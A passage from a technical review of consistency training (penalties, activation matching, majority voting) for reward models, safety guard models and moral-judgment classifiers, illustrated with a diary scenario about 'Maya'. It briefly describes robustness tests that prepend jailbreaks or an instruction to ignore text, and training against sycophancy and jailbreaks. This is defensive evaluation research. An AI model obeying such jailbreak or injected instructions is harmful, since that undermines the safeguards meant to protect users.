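where $\tilde\Delta$ is the margin after rewording. Say the scores are 2 and 1 for the original pair and 5 and 4 for the reworded one. Both margins are 1, so the predicted preference is 73% either way and the margin penalty is zero. A penalty on raw scores would be $3^2+3^2=18$.

The right penalty depends on what the developer reworded. If only the scenario in the prompt changed, a shift common to all responses is harmless, because responses compete only with others to the same prompt. If the responses changed, the shift matters because a model trained against these scores could gain 3 points just by adopting the new wording, so the developer should penalize changes in raw scores. There is still one reason to penalize changes in margins for reworded responses. Wu and colleagues point out that some changes, such as adding quotation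 marks, may justify a slightly lower score for style, and a change that affects both responses equally should not change their ranking.

Bradley-Terry training can include other consistency terms too. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) adds one that links the scores of neighboring steps within a single response.

### Training on the judge's own answer

Prompted language models can supply their own targets. The method, bias-augmented consistency training, starts from a clean prompt $x_0$ and other versions of it that should get the same answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss as

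$$L_{\text{BCT}}=-\sum_{x\in\mathcal X\setminus\{x_0\}}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_0)$$

The set of versions is $\mathcal X$, the probability that the model being trained writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the weights before training are $\theta_0$. The model answers the clean prompt once, and training then makes that answer more probable for all the other versions.

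Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied consistency training to questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer and to disguised harmful requests. They used fresh answers from the model itself instead of a stored dataset because the developer's guidelines may have changed since the stored answers were written, and because answers from an older, weaker model can make the new model worse.

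The loss relies on the clean answer being good, but in the diary case the model has a 30% chance of sampling the verdict "wrong". Every rewording would then be trained toward that verdict, whatever the annotators thought. Averaged over many samples, the loss on version (b) is 0.738. Of this, 0.611 comes from the model's uncertainty about the original, which training on (b) can't change, and the remaining 0.127 is the same KL divergence as before. On average, training the model on its own sampled answers is therefore equivalent to a KL penalty with its answer probabilities on the original held fixed.

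Reworded moral scenarios also lack an obvious clean version. When a user adds "I like answer A" to a prompt, the clean version is the prompt without that hint. But no similar rule determines whether "read" or "snooped" is the clean description of what Maya did. The human-written original is a convenient reference, but its wording may be what distorts the verdict.

### Matching internal activations

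Activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, compares what happens inside the network. As a language model reads, it builds a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and updates it layer by layer. The loss is

$$L_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb E_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x)-\text{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x)$ is the vector at token $t$ and layer $l$ for the altered prompt, $h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)$ is the initial model's vector for the clean prompt, and $\mathbb E_{t,l}$ averages over matching tokens and all layers. The stop-gradient, sg, makes the clean vector a fixed target that training cannot move.

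Before training a model this way, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea on a small model. They gave it a prompt containing a hint and replaced its vectors with those from the same prompt without the hint. The model then resisted the hint 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the vectors at just one layer gave 65%, so they matched all layers in training.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, proposed two more targets inside the network. One is the set of intermediate features in each layer, which they compare by direction:

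$$1-\frac{h\cdot\tilde h}{\|h\|\,\|\tilde h\|}$$

This is zero when the clean features $h$ and the altered features $\tilde h$ point the same way. The other target is attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence measures how much these weights differ between the clean and altered versions.

All these losses assume that the developer can pair up tokens in the two texts, which is awkward for rewordings. Irpan and colleagues found that matching every position made training unstable, so they matched only the longest ending the two prompts shared. This suited their altered prompts, which wrapped extra text around an unchanged question, but the diary sentence ends differently once its clauses are swapped. A developer could put the scenario first, follow it with a fixed question such as "Was this acceptable?",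 and match only the question's tokens. Attention is a poorer target here, because the swap moves the relevant words and the model should attend to their new positions.

Matching activations is also a stricter requirement than matching verdicts. The model may need to represent that version (b) calls the diary private, even if the word shouldn't change its answer.

### Why a penalty needs labels

A judge that ignores its input gets the lowest possible value on a pure consistency penalty. For example, if a judge gives "wrong" a probability of 0.5 for every text, its output is the same for each original and rewording, so the squared difference, KL and JS are all zero. The same is true of any constant output $c$, because $D(c,c)=0$ for each of these measures.

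Pres and colleagues warn that a model trained only for consistency could settle into overly cautious answers that never contradict one another. They therefore combine consistency with an ordinary loss on individual examples. Their alternative is to apply consistency training after ordinary training and penalize drift from the earlier model.

The label loss penalizes a constant answer. If half the training labels are "wrong", a judge that always answers 0.5 has a label loss of $\log 2=0.693$ per scenario, while a judge that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105. But if $\lambda$ is very large, the constant judge can still have the lower total loss. If the better judge's average squared difference is 0.0625, as in the diary case, this happens once $\lambda$ exceeds about 9.4. Training would normally find something better than either, but the example shows that including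 labels does not fully protect against constant answers.

A model can become more consistent without becoming better at moral judgment, even if it doesn't give every scenario the same verdict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports one such case in a model trained on moral arguments it had scored itself.

### A fixed anchor or a mutual pull

A symmetric penalty moves the outputs for both the original scenario and its rewording. With the squared difference and $\lambda=10$, the penalty pushes the original's log-odds of "wrong" up by 1.05, while the label pushes them down by only 0.30, so the original at first moves away from its own label. The label's effect eventually becomes the larger one because the penalty shrinks as the outputs converge, but until then a bad rewording can disturb a correct verdict.

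With a fixed anchor, the consistency penalty pushes the model's verdict on the rewording toward its verdict on the original, but not the reverse. This makes sense when the original has a reliable label and the rewording came from an imperfect paraphraser. A symmetric penalty, which pushes each verdict toward the other, makes more sense when there is no reason to trust one verdict over the other.

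A fixed anchor can come from the current model or the initial model. Xie and colleagues copy the current model at each step and block the penalty from changing the copy's output. The anchor still moves as the model learns from the label on the original scenario. Irpan and colleagues instead keep the initial model's outputs or activations. This anchor rules out a judge that gives every scenario the same verdict, unless the initial model already did so, but it also preserves the initial model's mistakes.

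Training on labels while anchoring to the initial model can push apart the probabilities the model gives to two versions of a scenario. In the diary case, the label moves the original's probability of "wrong" from 0.30 toward 0, while the anchor would hold version (b) at 0.30. A developer who also trains on labels should therefore anchor to the current model.

### How strong to make the penalty

The right weight $\lambda$ on agreement between rewordings depends on how often the rewordings preserve the verdict. Yang and colleagues show that if an alteration never changes the probabilities of the labels, $\lambda$ can in principle be infinite, which makes agreement mandatory. If some alterations do change them, $\lambda$ has to be finite.

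Their analysis also gives a reason to prefer penalties to copied labels. In a simple linear model, the expected error after training is

$$\frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}})\sigma^2}{N}\ \text{with an infinite penalty},\qquad \frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}}+d')\sigma^2}{N}\ \text{with copied labels}$$

where $d$ is the number of input features, $d_{\text{aug}}$ is the number of independent directions in which the alterations change the input, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, and $N$ is the number of originals. The extra term $d'$ is between 0 and $d_{\text{aug}}$. With 30 features, alterations in 20 directions, 50 originals and $\sigma^2=1$, the error is 0.2 with the penalty and between 0.2 and 0.6 with copied labels. The penalty tells the model outright to ignore those 20 directions, whereas copied labels leave it to work this out from noisy examples.

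When alterations change the right answer, copied labels cause a bias that more data can't remove, because a fixed share of the labels is wrong. In the linear model, a penalty with the best finite $\lambda$ avoids this bias, and the error shrinks toward zero as the number of labeled originals grows.

Yang and colleagues then compared the methods on 10,000 labeled images, with seven altered copies of each. Copied labels gave an accuracy of 69.4%.

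| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 70.5% | 68.7% |

The penalty lost its advantage over copied labels when images were heavily distorted. With one random distortion per copy, the penalty at $\lambda=10$ led by 70.7% to 68.6%. After ten successive distortions, which can make an image unrecognizable, it trailed by 69.0% to 69.7%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the penalty was forcing agreement between images whose labels really differed. They did not adjust $\lambda$ for the heavier distortion, so the result is consistent with the theory, but it shows that the theoretical advantage depends on tuning.

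A value of $\lambda$ from one study does not transfer to another, because each penalty has its own scale. Wu and colleagues use 10 for a penalty on reward scores, while Irpan and colleagues use 0.0001 for one on activations. The developer has to try several values on held-out scenarios. These should include contrast pairs, because the largest $\lambda$ will always score best if agreement is the only measure.

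### Rewordings of unlabeled scenarios

A consistency penalty can also use unlabeled scenarios, such as the many Reddit posts outside any dataset. Xie and colleagues explain the benefit with a network that links two texts if a single rewording can turn one into the other. Copying a label to rewordings reaches only the labeled text's direct neighbors, but the penalty can pass the label along a chain of rewordings, so one label may be enough for a whole connected group. In their illustration with 15 texts, copying determines 9 of the labels and the penalty determines all 15.

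The argument holds only if every line connects texts that should have the same label. If one rewording drops Maya's motive, it links the texts about worried sisters to the texts about people who read diaries for no stated reason, and each group's labels can then spread to the other. A label copied onto the distorted text would also be wrong, but that error would not spread to other texts.

Two of Xie and colleagues' refinements affect how the method treats borderline cases. Masking skips a text unless the model's top probability exceeds a threshold. The diary scenario, at 0.70, would fall below the 0.8 threshold they used for some image tasks. The 0.5 threshold they used for a task with many categories would skip almost nothing here, because with only two verdicts the top probability is always at least 0.5. Sharpening moves the target probabilities closer to 0 or 1 before the comparison.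 At their setting, it would turn the original's 0.30 probability of "wrong" into 0.11. Masking seems prudent for moral scenarios because it skips hard cases, while sharpening trains the model to be more confident about them than it was.

Without labels, the developer must also decide which version to trust. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, let the versions vote. If more than half of the $V$ versions of an input get the same answer $c^*$, that answer becomes the target for all of them:

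$$L_{\text{vote}}=-\frac1V\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log P_\theta(c^*\mid x_v)$$

One method skips a scenario if the model's verdicts on its reworded versions have no majority. Otherwise, it adds two terms to the training objective. A Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence term draws together the predictions for the versions that most confidently support the majority verdict, and a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence term pulls the predictions for the remaining versions toward that group's average.

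The method averages only the most confident versions that agree with the majority verdict, because a poor version would distort an average of all of them. Suppose the probabilities of "wrong" for five wordings are 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.90. The overall average is 0.40, but the two most confident majority versions average 0.225. Excluding the fifth wording improves the target if the judge simply misread it. But if that wording left out Maya's motive, the judge's verdict on it may be correct, and the majority vote would then overrule it.

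### When the original label is wrong or contested

Suppose a careless annotator marked the original diary scenario "wrong". Copying the label to five rewordings turns one mistake into six training examples. With a penalty for inconsistent verdicts, the mistaken label appears only once, but the total loss for this scenario alone is still lowest when the judge marks Maya's action "wrong" in every version. Correctly labeled scenarios about worried relatives may shift the judge's verdicts on the rewordings back toward "acceptable", and the penalty may then shift its verdict on the original too.

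Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise*, found evidence of this in image classifiers. As a network memorized false labels, its verdicts on an image and on altered copies of it came apart, and this happened more around falsely labeled images than around correctly labeled ones. A penalty on such differences makes false labels harder to memorize. Their loss is

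$$\text{JS}_\pi\Big(y,\tfrac{P_1+P_2}{2}\Big)+(1-\pi)\,\text{JS}(P_1,P_2)$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the outputs for two altered copies of an image, $y$ is the label written as a distribution with all its weight on one class, and $\text{JS}_\pi$ is a version of the JS divergence that gives weight $\pi$ to the label and $1-\pi$ to the prediction.

Most of the gain came from the new label loss, and the penalty added less. With 60% random label noise on a 100-class task, accuracy was 44.4% with cross-entropy, 64.4% with a JS label loss and no penalty, and 70.2% with the full loss. The label loss probably helped because it is bounded, which limits how much a false label can affect training. A developer with doubtful labels should therefore consider replacing the label loss as well as adding a penalty.

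Errors in moral labels are also unlikely to be random. If the annotators share a prejudice, the labels on similar scenarios will contain the same error, so they won't correct the model. Training the model to give the same verdict across wordings will then make it apply the prejudice more consistently.

A contested label is a different problem, because there may be no mistake to correct. If 40% of annotators say "wrong", the majority label is "acceptable", and both objectives drive the probability of "wrong" toward 0. Copied labels do so with six examples and the penalty with one. The better remedy is to keep the split. With $s$ as the share of annotators who said "wrong", the label loss becomes

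$$-s\log p-(1-s)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=s$. In the diary case, copying this split to version (b) would raise the original from 0.30 to 0.40 and lower (b) from 0.55 to 0.40. It assumes that people would divide in the same way over the rewording, which a developer can check with independent judges.

### Verdicts, probabilities and the general framework

A penalty on the squared difference between a model's probabilities for two wordings of a scenario can come mostly from scenarios where the verdict doesn't change. With a verdict threshold of 0.5, outputs of 0.49 and 0.51 give opposite verdicts but a penalty of only 0.0004, while outputs of 0.05 and 0.45 give the same verdict and a penalty of 0.16. The penalty does preserve uncertainty, since two outputs of 0.40 are not penalized. Training on hard targets, such as the majority vote, directly encourages matching verdicts but pushes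 every probability toward 0 or 1.

The general framework of Pres and colleagues covers both kinds of agreement. They define a consistency function $\phi$ that takes inputs and the answers to them:

$$\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)=\mathbf 1\big[R(x_1,x_2)\rightarrow S(y_1,y_2)\big]-1$$

As before, $R$ relates the inputs and $S$ relates the answers. The bracket is 1 when the rule holds, so $\phi$ is 0 for consistent answers and −1 for a violation. Answers to unrelated inputs can never violate the rule. The framework extends to any number of inputs, and it offers three ways to combine $\phi$ with an ordinary loss $L(\theta)$:

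- As a hard constraint, training minimizes $L(\theta)$ over only those models whose average $\phi$ is 0. Ordinary training can't easily enforce this, so developers would more often discard inconsistent answers when the model is in use.
- As a soft penalty, training minimizes $L(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb E[\phi]$, where $\mathbb E[\phi]$ is the average over answers sampled from the model.
- Posterior regularization finds the consistent distribution of answers closest to the model's own and moves the model toward it. In practice, developers usually generate answers, keep the consistent ones and train on those.

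Because $\phi$ is applied to sampled answers, the soft penalty, unlike the divergences, can be positive even when the judge gives both wordings the same probability. Two sampled diary verdicts disagree with probability $0.30\times0.45+0.55\times0.70=0.52$. If both outputs were exactly 0.40, sampled verdicts would still disagree 48% of the time. The penalty disappears only when the judge is certain, so on a scenario that divides people, it would train away uncertainty that the judge ought to have.

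Sampled verdicts are discrete, so training cannot differentiate through them directly as it can with probabilities. Pres and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning, in which the model samples answers and $\phi$ is the reward.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, describe the same family of methods through four choices: how to alter the input, which output or internal state to compare, how to measure the difference, and how to enforce agreement. Their generic loss is

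$$L=\mathbb E_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\big[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\big]$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two alterations of input $x$, $f_\theta$ is whatever the developer compares, and $d$ is the distance. Squared differences, divergences and activation matching are all special cases.

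## What training on rewordings has achieved

Training on rewordings usually makes a model's outputs more consistent, but its effect on accuracy is less reliable. Most of the experiments tested general reward models, safety filters or ordinary language tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about scenarios like Maya's.

### Reward models trained on paraphrased responses

Wu and colleagues ran the best-documented experiment in March 2025. They built their test, reWordBench, by altering the texts in RewardBench, a standard collection of response pairs used to check whether a reward model scores the better response higher. They used 28 kinds of alteration, none of which should change which response is better. Some add quotation marks or typos, some paraphrase both the prompt and the responses, and some put a jailbreak (text meant to defeat a model's safety training) before a harmful request.

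Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy, sometimes falling below the 50% expected from guessing. In the arithmetic problems, the answer was always in one format in the right solutions and another in the wrong ones. Swapping the formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

Wu and colleagues then trained three reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations with scored responses. Llama-3-70B paraphrased each response, with instructions to keep the meaning completely the same. The standard model trained only on the originals. The second also trained on the paraphrases, which were given the same scores as the originals. The third was trained with a penalty, of strength 10, for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly and the drops in percentage points.

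| Subset | Training | Original text | Altered text | Drop | Drop, paraphrases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| | Copied scores | 93.0 | 80.8 | 12.2 | 3.1 |
| | Penalty | 90.5 | 82.6 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| | Copied scores | 67.5 | 54.6 | 12.9 | 6.8 |
| | Penalty | 66.4 | 57.7 | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
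| | Copied scores | 79.8 | 72.6 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| | Penalty | 78.9 | 73.1 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 4.9 |
| | Copied scores | 85.2 | 67.0 | 18.2 | 4.9 |
| | Penalty | 84.9 | 69.1 | 15.8 | 5.5 |

The penalty gave the smallest overall drop in accuracy from original to altered text on every subset. This drop can shrink because a model does better on altered text or because it does worse on the originals. On Chat Hard, which contains pairs with subtle differences, the drop fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Accuracy on altered text rose by 3.6 points, but more than half of the apparent gain in robustness came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the originals.

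On Safety, which tests whether a model prefers a refusal when one is appropriate, the penalty lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on the original texts and 2.2 points on the altered ones. The gap between them narrowed only because accuracy fell more on the originals. Wu and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because HelpSteer2 lacks explicit safety examples. They also note that HelpSteer2 has no code or arithmetic, yet accuracy on altered Reasoning texts improved. Safety is the subset closest to moral judgment, so this exception matters more here than the three successes.

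Wu and colleagues regard accuracy on altered text as the better measure of quality, since a model can do well on the originals by exploiting quirks such as the answer formats. That is a fair reason not to worry much about the lower original scores on Chat and Reasoning, but it doesn't apply to Safety, where scores fell on both the original and the altered text.

Training on paraphrases improved accuracy on paraphrased Safety texts, and copying scores helped more than the penalty did. Subtracting the paraphrase drop from the original accuracy gives a rough accuracy on these texts of 73% for the standard model, 77% with copied scores and 75% with the penalty. Copying scores raised accuracy on paraphrases by about 5 points but lowered it on the originals by about the same amount.

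On Chat Hard, neither method reduced the paraphrase drop by more than a fraction of a point, although the same model had written the training and test paraphrases under the same instruction. One possible explanation is that the paraphraser smoothed away the subtle flaw that made one response worse. No training could recover the right ranking in that case, and the model would be right to change its answer. Wu and colleagues checked the paraphrases by hand only on a small scale, so their results can't settle this. (The paraphrase figures for Reasoning are hard to interpret because they describe paraphrasing as not applicable to mathematics and code, which make up that subset.)

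The most surprising result is that training only on paraphrases also made the model more robust to other alterations. On Chat Hard, the penalty-trained model's accuracy fell by an average of 8.9 points under these alterations, compared with 17.1 for the standard model. One of them, which has little in common with paraphrasing, begins the prompt with a copy of the better response and an instruction to ignore it. A stronger penalty made the model more robust to this alteration. The penalty may work partly by making the model less sensitive to any change in the text, which would also explain why accuracy on the original text fell on all four subsets. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on altered text rose on three of them.

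Wu and colleagues also tested whether the penalty-trained model is more useful for choosing outputs. A language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model chose the one it scored highest. Llama-3-70B, the judge, preferred the penalty-trained model's choice over the standard model's in up to 59% of cases. When they kept only pairs of nearly equal length, the win rates in three settings were 58%, 57% and 52%. Each of these comparisons had only 100 to 250 pairs, so the 52% result is compatible with no difference. Llama-3-70B had also written the training paraphrases and may favor responses in its own style. It judged which response was better in general, so the results provide little evidence about moral judgment.

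### Paraphrasing the scenario instead of the response

Wu and colleagues do not say why paraphrasing prompts, which usually contain the moral scenario, did worse in their preliminary tests. A plausible reason is that responses are judged against the prompt. If a paraphraser turns "name two animals" into "name some animals", a list of five is no longer a mistake, but its score, copied from the original, still reflects one. Paraphrasing a response can introduce errors too, but it leaves the prompt unchanged.

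The same risk applies to a reward model that scores advice to Maya. If the paraphrased prompt leaves out her fear, "you did the right thing" becomes a worse answer, so the copied score is wrong even though the response is the same. A classifier that reads only the scenario has no separate response, so the preliminary result may not apply to it.

Later work suggests that a reward model can become more robust without losing accuracy on the original texts. Srivastava and colleagues trained on pairs that differ in quality as well as on pairs labeled as ties. They tested their models on their own reconstruction of reWordBench, which Wu and colleagues had not yet released. The model trained with answers altered by the open model Gemma-3-27B reached 67.9% accuracy on reWordBench, compared with 60.0% for a standard reward model. It was also more accurate on the original RewardBench (85.2% versus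 80.6%) and on its Safety subset (83.5% versus 76.1%).

Srivastava and colleagues made these ties by placing two answers under an unrelated question, so that neither was relevant and the model had no good reason to prefer one. They also tried using paraphrases as ties. Every kind of tie they tested made the model more robust than training on quality differences alone, but paraphrases did not give the best result on either benchmark. They argue that a paraphraser may change content that matters, and that its variations don't resemble those that occur when a reward model is used. Their training data and starting models differed from Wu and colleagues', so the comparison doesn't prove that the quality pairs protected accuracy, but it does show that robustness can improve without the loss on Safety.

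### Safety classifiers trained to agree

The closest thing to a direct test on moral judgment models is a study of guard models, which are classifiers that check whether another model's response is harmful. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained six guard models to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same response. A small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hateful language. It also paraphrased them and judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning.

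Before training, rewording a response changed a guard model's confident "unsafe" verdicts much more often than its confident "safe" ones. Between 36% and 75% of the responses it confidently called unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it called safe, while fewer than 1% of those it confidently called safe had a paraphrase that it called unsafe.

The training used no human labels. For each set of paraphrases, Pinneri and Louizos computed one target score and trained the model to move every score in the set toward it. Using the average as the target gave some of the lowest flip rates, so a developer who looked only at flip rates would have chosen it. But it also pushed scores upward until the models leaned toward calling everything safe. In some models, no response remained in the "confidently unsafe" group. Accuracy on a separate set of human-labeled responses fell by 0.7% for the larger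 models and 1.3% for the smaller ones.

The preferred target depends on how the paraphrases' scores are distributed. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, close to the less safe majority. If a few look much less safe, it is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th, which leans slightly toward "unsafe". The table shows the results with this target, in percent.

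| Guard model | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5 | 24.7 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9 | 18.2 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9 | 9.1 | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4 | 15.2 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8 | 15.7 | 47.7 | 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0 | 6.5 | 48.0 | 49.1 |

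Flip rates fell sharply, and accuracy rose for five of the six models, with an average gain of 1.6 percentage points across all six. Some of that gain may come from the target's lean toward "unsafe" rather than from consistency, because a lean toward "safe" lowered accuracy and a lean the other way could raise it. Pinneri and Louizos could have tested this by moving each untrained model's decision threshold by the same amount.

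The flip rates also make the problem, and perhaps the improvement, look larger than they are. Each rate is an unweighted average over three groups of responses (confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe), and the groups seem to be very unequal in size. A rate of 0.06% in one safe group requires well over a thousand responses, while rates such as 75.00% and 83.33% are typical of tiny groups (three in four, or five in six). The share of *all* responses with a flip is probably far below the averages in the table.

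These rates can change simply because responses move between groups. Pinneri and Louizos tried temperature scaling, which makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme without moving any of them across 50%. ShieldGemma's flip rate among ambiguous responses fell from 50% to 3%, although no verdict had changed. Training on paraphrases also shifts scores, so part of its effect on flip rates may come from responses changing groups.

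One test of whether the training carried over to new wording used responses rewritten as Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk. Flip rates for confidently unsafe responses fell in all six models, in one case from 85% to 27%. But flip rates for confidently safe responses rose in three of the six, including from 19% to 27% for the larger Granite model.

The main doubt is whether the paraphrases preserve the original meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested their equivalence judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and only 64% of the pairs it accepted met their standard of at least 4 out of 5. Keeping only the judge's most confident approvals raised that share to 92% but captured fewer than 7% of the equivalent pairs. The failure rate may be lower among real paraphrases, since most are closer in meaning than random test pairs. Still, the judge is weak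 protection against small changes that matter morally.

Two of their own examples, both from Llama Guard 3 8B, show what agreement can do:

- The model gave a safety score of 0.26 to a statement that mentally disabled people should be kept away from society. It gave 0.87 to a formal version that recommended separating them "for their own protection". After training, the scores were 0.09 and 0.25. The new version adds a motive, but most people would call both statements harmful, so the change looks like an improvement.
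- The model gave 0.21 to "Don't let anyone in" and 0.90 to "Prevent any unauthorized access". After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, so it called both unsafe. But the second sentence is ordinary security advice, and it doesn't mean the same as the first. The trained model became more consistent by making a new mistake.

These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

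### Moral classifiers themselves

Guard models judge whether a response is harmful, which is a narrower task than judging what somebody did and why. There is less evidence for classifiers of everyday moral scenarios. *Extended Japanese Commonsense Morality Dataset with Masked Token and Label Enhancement* (Ohashi, Nakagawa and Iyatomi, 2024) applies data augmentation to a moral dataset. Its technique involves the labels as well as the words, so it differs from giving a faithful paraphrase the same label as the original scenario.

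*Ethic-BERT* (2025) describes a classifier for scenarios about common sense, justice, virtue and duty. The paper attributes the classifier's improvement over earlier models to several changes together, including data augmentation and training all of the network's layers, so this result doesn't show how much the augmentation contributed.

The rest of the evidence comes from tasks with no moral content. These tasks have known answers, so researchers can tell whether a model became more accurate or only more consistent.

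### Rewording the question around a fixed text

Hejabi and colleagues tested their majority-vote method on 11 datasets of language tasks, with 4 to 15 prompt templates for each. A template is a fixed wording of the question into which the researchers insert the text. They measured F1 and agreement, which is the chance that the model gives the same answer with two randomly chosen templates. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, agreement rose by an average of 11.6 points and F1 by 8.9. Llama-3.2-3B showed similar gains.

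The averages hide an important difference between datasets, shown here for Qwen.

| Task | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1: does one text follow from another? | 52.3 | 78.9 | 39.2 | 58.4 |
| StoryCloze: which ending fits the story? | 85.2 | 97.3 | 85.4 | 96.3 |
| CB: does a claim follow from a text? | 46.7 | 50.3 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| WSC: whom does a pronoun refer to? | 74.3 | 75.2 | 42.4 | 41.7 |
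| WiC: does a word have the same sense twice? | 85.0 | 87.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 |

Agreement rose on all five tasks, but F1 clearly improved only on the first two. Hejabi and colleagues found that the majority answers were least reliable on the other three, where the untrained model was already weak. Taking the majority of a model's own answers helps when the model is usually right and its errors are scattered.

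Most of the benefit came from training on the majority answer. This alone, without the terms that draw the probabilities together, raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4. An older method that pulls every version toward the average of all versions lowered agreement by 0.4 points. Averaging also did badly in the guard models.

The method also carried over to new data. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations and agreement rose in 64. They also checked for collapse, in which a model becomes consistent by treating different cases alike, by comparing the model's internal representations of examples with different correct labels. The model had not collapsed on the entailment dataset RTE, where examples with the same label moved closer together and the distance between labels grew slightly, from 0.028 to 0.032.

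But a template changes only the wording around the text. For the diary scenario, a different template might replace "Was this acceptable?" with "Did Maya do anything wrong?" and adjust the answer options to match. Templates can't remove her motive from the scenario, so these results provide little evidence about the danger from an imperfect paraphraser.

### When the penalty adds little

Sadrieh and Štefánik reached a much less favorable conclusion about consistency penalties in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (September 2026). They trained four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets covering kinds of task absent from the training data. They checked the templates by hand and removed any that changed the task.

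One study compared a consistency penalty with simpler methods that train on the correct answer under each of several templates. The most dependable of these methods used only one template in each batch, the group of examples behind a single weight update. For Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the score under the worst template to 0.363, from 0.210 when training used one template per dataset. The score measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty usually did no better than the simpler methods. One exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where it gave the best average and worst-template accuracy on a second measure.

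Sadrieh and Štefánik then tested whether the penalty reduced the differences between templates. On held-out examples from the training tasks, the two Llama models had the smallest differences when trained with it. This advantage did not carry over to the new tasks, where Llama-3.2-1B had larger differences with the penalty than with any other method that used several templates. Training on several templates had already cut the differences by a factor of two to five, so there was little left for the penalty to reduce.

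None of the methods came close to solving the problem, and the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40 to 57% of performance. Putting all the templates for one example into the same batch worked poorly, because different templates pushed 57 to 64% of the weights in opposite directions. This matters for paraphrase augmentation, where it is natural to put a scenario and all its rewordings in one batch. A consistency penalty normally needs at least two versions in the same batch, so adding the penalty limits how far a developer can separate them.

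*Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, February 2026) reports an outright failure of training on rewordings. Basu trained a small classifier to recognize what users want from a digital assistant, such as checking email. The classifier had only eight training examples of each kind of request. Basu made three variants of each example by swapping, deleting or repeating words, and penalized the classifier for giving different predictions for an example and its variant.

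On a benchmark with eight kinds of request, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 90.9% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%. Basu attributes these differences to noise. Training took more than three times as long. On a harder benchmark with 20 kinds, accuracy stayed near 21.6% and consistency fell from 66.5% to 58.8%. The results on the harder benchmark deserve little weight, because Basu elsewhere reports 55.3% for the same ordinary classifier on that benchmark.

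Basu's explanation is that the classifier already learned by pulling examples with the same label together, so the penalty added nothing. Another likely cause is that the random word edits changed what the requests meant. The requests are often only a few words long, and deleting "send" from "send email to Alice" removes what the user wants. The experiment is therefore a poor test of paraphrases. It does illustrate the risk of using random word edits in their place, which also applies to moral scenarios, since deleting "not" from "she did not have his permission" can reverse the verdict.

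### What could explain the differences

How much the penalty helps depends largely on what it is compared with. Hejabi and colleagues compared their method with an untrained model and an older method that also used no labels, while Wu and colleagues used a standard reward model trained on only one wording of each response. When Sadrieh and Štefánik gave the simpler methods correct answers under many templates, most of the penalty's advantage vanished. Even in Wu and colleagues' experiment, copied scores did better than the penalty on paraphrased Safety texts. A developer who has labels should therefore try copying them to checked rewordings first, and keep a penalty only if it improves on that.

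The results also depend on the choice of test. Wu and colleagues used the same paraphraser for training and testing, while Sadrieh and Štefánik tested on unfamiliar tasks. A moral judgment model trained on scenarios about families and friends might give consistent verdicts when similar scenarios are reworded, but inconsistent ones when the scenarios are about medicine or war.

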